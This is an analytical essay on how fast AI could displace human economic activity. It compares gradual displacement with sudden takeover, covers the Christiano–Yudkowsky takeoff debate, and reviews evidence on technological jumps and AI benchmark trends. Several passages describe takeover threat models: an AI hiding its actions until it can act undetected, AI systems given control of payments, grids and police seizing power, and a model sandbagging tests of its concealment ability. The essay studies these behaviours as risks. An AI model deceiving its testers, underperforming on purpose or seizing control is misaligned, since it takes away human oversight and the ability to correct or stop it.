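Their difficulty is getting power to a particular place soon enough. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* forecasts that nuclear and solar power will meet more of AI's demand after 2030, but says the infrastructure they need takes far longer to build than AI sites. The centre is a think tank critical of efforts to replace fossil fuels, and its point is more convincing for nuclear power than for solar. Developers can often build a solar farm in a year or so, though they may wait much longer for a connection to the grid. In Binder's model, too, electricity is the slowest of the important sectors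 to expand.

Chips are harder to judge. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a new factory usually takes several years to build and bring into full production. Binder, commenting as djbinder, doubts that chips would hold back a mature machine economy, because they make up a small part of the equipment it needs, but concedes that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the model's larger sectors. The model also treats the United States as a closed economy, but American companies get most of their advanced chips from Taiwan, and the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips come from the Netherlands.

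The number of chips the economy would need depends on how efficiently AI can do human work. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. At the central estimate, one server costing about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, would replace 130 workers. The server would use 12 kilowatts, or about 92 watts per worker, close to what a human body uses.

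If AI needed 1,000 times as much computing power as this, replacing each worker would take about eight servers, costing more than $3 million in total. Replacing 100 million workers would then require about 9 terawatts, nearly half of all the energy people use now. Binder accepts that costs this high would slow growth a lot, but expects them to fall quickly.

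## Whether gradual displacement differs in kind from sudden takeover

If machines produced 1% of the world's output and doubled it every year, while the rest of the economy kept doubling every 15 years, they would produce 99% after about 14 years. That would be sudden compared with the spread of farming but gradual compared with a coup. People who call one AI scenario gradual and another sudden may mean any of five differences, and past displacements have combined these in many ways.

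### Five differences between gradual and sudden change

1. Speed is how long the change takes.
2. Smoothness is whether the change follows its earlier trend or jumps away from it.
3. Concentration is how much of the power ends up with one person, company or state.
4. Intent is whether anyone sets out to seize power.
5. Reversibility is whether the losers can recover what they lost.

| Case | Time taken | Trend | Who gained | Did they want control? | Did the losers recover? |
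|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming in Europe | About 3,000 years | Fairly steady | Many farming families | Mostly not | No |
| Conquest of Mexico | Two years | Sudden break | One expedition and its king | Yes | Partly, after 300 years |
| East India Company | Several generations | A series of steps | One company | Eventually | Yes, in 1947 |
| Replacement of farm horses | Four decades | Fairly steady | Millions of farmers | No | No |
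| Hunt for bison hides | About 13 years | Sudden break | Many rival crews | No | A few protected herds |

The speed of a takeover is a poor guide to the intent behind it or to how permanent it will be. The conquest of Mexico and the bison hunt were both quick, but Cortés wanted to rule, while the hide hunters wanted leather. The East India Company also came to want power, but it took generations to get it. European foragers never got their land back from farmers who arrived over thousands of years, but India, which was also taken over slowly, regained its independence.

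Debates about AI tend to bundle the five together. In the usual takeover story, one AI system suddenly pulls ahead and seizes power on purpose, and nobody can undo the result. In the usual gradual story, progress is slow and smooth, and many organisations share the power without meaning any harm. Other combinations are possible. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a loss that is unintended but permanent. Hanson expects a transition too fast for most institutions to keep up with, with many owners sharing the gains.

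### How long one group takes to outgrow another

A simple model separates speed from smoothness. Suppose one group makes up 1% of an economy and grows at rate a, while everyone else grows at the slower rate b. After t years,

faster group ÷ slower group = (1 ÷ 99) × e^((a − b) × t)

The faster group makes up 99% of the total when this ratio reaches 99. The ratio has then grown by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801, so

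t = ln 9,801 ÷ (a − b) ≈ 9.19 ÷ (a − b)

The yearly growth rate is 0.693 divided by the doubling time in years. The first three rows of the table use doubling times close to those of farming, industry and a robot economy. The last row uses one closer to Hanson's faster forecasts.

| Faster group doubles every | Slower group doubles every | From 1% to 10% | From 10% to 50% | From 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
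| 900 years | Never | 3,100 years | 2,900 years | 12,000 years |
| 15 years | 900 years | 53 years | 48 years | 200 years |
| 1 year | 15 years | 3.7 years | 3.4 years | 14 years |
| 1 month | 15 years | 3.5 months | 3.2 months | 13 months |

Every row follows the same smooth curve, stretched or squeezed in time, so a change can be smooth and still be over in 13 months.

The model leaves out conquest and imitation, which is probably why its figure for farming is too long. Farming has existed for only about 10,000 years, and foragers were already a small minority centuries ago.

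The slower group's output never shrinks in the model. In the 14-year row, it nearly doubles while the group's share of the economy falls from 99% to 1%. People in that group could be richer than ever and still have almost no economic influence. But by then the whole economy would be about 190 times its original size. If energy use grew as much, machines would be running into Earth's limits on land and heat, and people might not keep what they had.

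### When change outruns elections and laws

Competition works much the same way at any speed. A farmer who leaves a valley unfarmed may lose it to another farmer, and a company that refuses to use AI may lose its customers. But speed matters because it determines who lives through the change and what they can do about it.

In the model, the farmers' share rises by at most about 0.02 percentage points a year, or 1.3 points in a 70-year life. Foragers could lose their own valley without ever learning that foraging was declining everywhere. In the 14-year row, the machines' share rises by up to 16 points a year. Families can adapt to slow change by raising children who do different work from their parents. Over 14 years, the change would mostly affect people who already held the old jobs, and they might have to retrain more than once.

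Fast change is easier to resist in one respect, because people remember how things were before. When change is slow, each generation can treat what it was born into as normal.

Elections and laws could easily come too late. In the 14-year row, machines go from 10% of output to half in less than one American presidential term. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. If a law took that long and was proposed when machines produced 10% of output, they would produce about 48% by the time it came into force.

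*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A government or company does this by repeatedly sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting. This loop can fail if the measurements are out of date or the action is mistimed. In the 13-month row, three-month-old statistics could show the machines' share as 10% when it was really about 47%.

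Legislators could save time by writing rules that tighten automatically as AI's share grows, much as some countries raise pensions in line with prices. But they would have to choose the right measure in advance, and companies would have a reason to keep their figures below the limit.

### Why the difference might be one of kind

One reason to treat gradual displacement separately from sudden takeover is that people can notice and correct mistakes along the way, whereas they would have no second chance to stop an AI that had already taken over. For example, in 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Other researchers reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed on a treaty in 1987, and the layer has begun to recover.

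Power may also remain more widely spread during gradual displacement. If several developers stay roughly level, people can use one company's AI to check another's. Some organisations might hand over too much to AI and fail, and others could learn from their mistakes.

Gradual displacement can happen without anyone intending harm, so investigators who look for a plot to seize power may find none. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that AI far below superintelligence could cause this. For example, if automated ordering systems disrupted the food supply in ways that nobody could trace, shoppers would have less control over whether they ate, even though no machine had gained control over them.

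Control also exists at different levels. A factory owner who lets AI schedule the shifts still decides what the factory makes. The owner loses more important control if AI starts choosing the products too, and loses even more if nobody at the company could take that power back. A sudden takeover would remove control at every level at once, but gradual displacement may give people time to decide which levels they care about.

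The remedies therefore differ. To prevent a takeover, developers can test AI systems for deception, limit what they can access and keep the ability to switch them off. To prevent gradual displacement, governments can tax AI, spread its ownership and keep people in charge of important decisions. An off switch would be little help against gradual displacement, because a society that relied on AI for food, electricity and policing could hardly use it without causing a disaster.

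### Why gradual change could still end in a takeover

These differences matter less if gradual displacement and sudden takeover have the same outcome. People left without land or income may take little comfort in knowing that nobody planned their loss. Slow harms also often go uncorrected. Doctors warned that lead was poisonous when companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, but the last country to sell the fuel for cars did not stop until 2021.

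Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about Covid in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about AI takeoff. He points out that regulators moved slowly and rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories, even though the waves of infection were fairly predictable. His example weakens the hope that warnings from AI would be enough to make governments act.

Smooth progress can also cross a threshold abruptly. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in a squash court in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each splitting atom causes an average of k more atoms to split. After 1,000 rounds, the reaction has changed by a factor of k¹⁰⁰⁰:

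0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000

If each fission causes an average of k further fissions, the reaction dies out when k is 0.99 and grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 generations when k is 1.01. The physicists might have moved from one to the other by adding a little more uranium. An hour before the reactor worked, it was close to working but produced almost nothing.

Yudkowsky thinks AI could behave the same way. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to wait, because people would probably catch it if it acted. One that could hide everything might act. If so, people who expect to see and correct small failures might see nothing alarming until then. This is possible, but it assumes that weaker AI systems already want something they must hide and are good at waiting. Systems that acted too early would give people warning.

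Gradual dependence could also make a later seizure of power easier. Egypt's sultans bought enslaved soldiers, the Mamluks, and came to rely on them because they seemed more loyal than other troops. In 1250 the Mamluks killed a new sultan and took power, ruling Egypt until 1517. If people spent years handing over a country's payments, power grid and police to AI systems, those systems, or any politician or executive who controlled them, would have a similar opportunity to seize power, perhaps within days.

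Gradual displacement differs from sudden takeover in intent, but the difference may be temporary, because a displacement that begins without anyone seeking power can give someone the means to seize it. Keeping the ability to run essential services without AI would help against both dangers, though this becomes more expensive as AI improves.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff

Whether people will get much warning depends partly on whether AI progress is smooth. Christiano argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that it will be, and proposed a test. He expected that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. To double in four years, it must grow by

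2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 19% a year

which is about six times the recent rate. Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but it would be faster than any growth the world economy has ever had. It would also mean that AI changed the world sooner, because weaker systems would already be transforming it before the most powerful ones arrived.

His main argument is that developers will probably build a slightly worse AI before an extremely intelligent one. The slightly worse AI should be nearly as useful, so people will invest in it and use it widely. By the time an AI could take over, the world would be full of other capable systems.

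Yudkowsky replied that having 95% of the technology doesn't mean having 95% of the effect, or even 10%. Chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but they haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon did and is now worth a tenth as much. Single companies are a rather unfair test, because the leader often takes most of a market. Online shopping as a whole grew fairly steadily for two decades.

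Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution selected for surviving offspring, not for the ability to build rockets, so usefulness could jump while reproductive success changed slowly. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he argued that usefulness should improve more steadily. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that AI might be different from evolution. He thought the human case still proves that a small change in design can produce a much more general mind, and that AI developers could stumble on such a change too.

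He also doubted that early AI would affect world output much, and expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". If a company can already design a vaccine in a day and then spends months on trials and approval, an AI that designs one in an hour barely speeds up its release.

### How their forecasts have done

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on because both expected the next few years to look fairly ordinary. Yudkowsky described his story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything and thought that someone with a better understanding of AI should also make better short-term forecasts. Yudkowsky replied that he could often say only that a trend might continue or break.

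Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one clear disagreement, over whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance. Christiano gave it under 4%, which he later raised to 8%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

To see how much this should change our minds, divide the chance that one forecaster gave the event by the chance the other gave it:

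16% ÷ 8% = 2

Someone who had thought the two equally good at forecasting AI mathematics should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. With Christiano's original figure, the odds would be at least four to one. Yudkowsky had also been more hopeful about computers proving theorems in general, and progress there has been fast. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

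The result is less helpful for the larger dispute, because Christiano had said a gold medal could come well before AI had massive economic effects. A surprise in mathematics therefore does not contradict his view of the economy. He also predicted a large rise in AI investment. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

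Some of Yudkowsky's guesses look worse. He suggested, very tentatively, that AI would kill everyone before self-driving cars became a commercial product. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, although no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person can.

World output was still growing by about 3% a year in 2025, which doesn't settle the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky because both expected ordinary growth at this stage. Christiano will be wrong if extremely powerful AI arrives while growth is still close to its usual rate, and Yudkowsky will be wrong if output doubles over four years before such AI arrives. If Yudkowsky is right, people may find out too late to act on it.

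### Jumps in earlier technologies

Past technologies give some idea of how often smooth trends break. AI Impacts examined 38 trends and counted any jump worth at least ten years of progress, calling those of 100 years or more large. It called a jump robust if it judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real surprise.

| Kind of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
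|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 10 years, and robust | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years, and robust | 14 | 12 |

About a third of the trends had a large, robust jump, but the researchers had picked likely candidates, so the rate for technology in general should be lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. If a more careful study confirmed a third of these as large and robust, as the paper supposes, the rate would be 8%.

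The risk of a sudden jump can look tiny when measured per year and substantial when measured per unit of progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that large, robust jumps happened about once per 1,000 years in each trend but supplied about 14% of all the progress. The second figure is probably the better guide to AI, since AI now improves more in a year than many technologies did in a century.

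Several jumps happened when steady progress reached a threshold. Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, even though aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years. The first aeroplane, in 1903, flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as an ocean liner, but could not fly far. By the time planes could cross the ocean without stopping, they were about four times as fast as the best liner. The planes had improved gradually, but the record jumped by as much as it would have risen in more than a century at the earlier rate.

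Intercontinental missiles are an even clearer case. An unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one that could do it was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace notes that someone watching both rockets and planes could have predicted this jump, which was not predictable from the speed record alone.

The size of a technological jump sometimes depends on which growth curve the researcher assumes. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship that first sailed in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. If their growth was speeding up towards an infinite size, as the data for warships suggest, the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

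Trends in one feature of a product, such as a ship's size, also had more jumps, averaging 4.6 compared with 0.7 for other trends. Only three trends measured overall value after costs, and none of them had a jump. Three trends are too few to rely on, but the result fits Christiano's view that the things people care about most improve more steadily.

Jumps also often began periods of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one change came with a jump. A new superconductor in 1987 raised the record temperature by more than a century's worth of progress, and the record then rose about 14 times as fast as before. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

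### How smooth AI progress has been

AI seems to have followed this pattern, with a small jump and then a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each predicted later results. Three of the measures had accelerated. The best fit was two straight lines, one for earlier models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

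The first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Epoch AI's latest fit to its Capabilities Index uses two lines, which are 4.7 points apart at that date. The earlier line rises by about 6 points a year, so the jump equals roughly nine months of progress at that rate. The newer line rises by 14 points a year. Thirteen reasoning models set records on the index up to June 2026, and the largest step between those records was only 6 points.

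The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to do better. The fourth did not accelerate. In that one, models had only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. AI may have improved more steadily and more slowly at work that is hard to check.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174. Epoch AI's trend line was at 168 that week, so the model was about five months ahead, at the top of the range that should contain 90% of results. Part of the lead may come from changes in the scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but Epoch AI later gave it 169. If the whole scale had moved by 3 points, Fable 5.2 would be only about 11 weeks ahead.

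Neither figure is anywhere near the ten years that AI Impacts requires, but that is less reassuring than it sounds. GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, scored 126. If all 48 points since then had arrived overnight, the jump would have been

48 ÷ 14 ≈ 3.4 years

at the recent rate, and 8 years at the earlier one. AI Impacts would not have counted it. When a trend is this steep, a change large enough to transform the world can still be too small to qualify as a discontinuity.

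A steady rise in ability can also look sudden when we count how many jobs AI can finish. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Clark (2026) describes the rise up to July in *Import AI 464*, and Anthropic reported the November result.

| Best AI system | Date | Projects completed | Successes per 100 failures |
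|---|---|---|---|
| Best at the index's launch | October 2025 | 2.5% | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 16.1% | 19 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 70 |

The success rate rose by less than 2 percentage points a month between the first two systems and by about 5 points a month between the last two, but the ratio of successes to failures grew by roughly 30% a month in both periods. Three results can't establish a trend, and different teams may have run the tests differently. Still, the results show how an AI improving at a steady rate could go from failing nearly all of a freelancer's projects to completing many of them in about a year.

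Employers may still see little change until AI passes a higher threshold. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Capabilities Index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. An employer who needs someone reliable might keep the same staff through years of AI progress and then replace many of them within months.

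The thresholds that matter most for a takeover are harder to measure. We can't tell from any score on these tests whether a model could hide its plans from its testers, and a model with that ability might have reason to do badly on a test for it.
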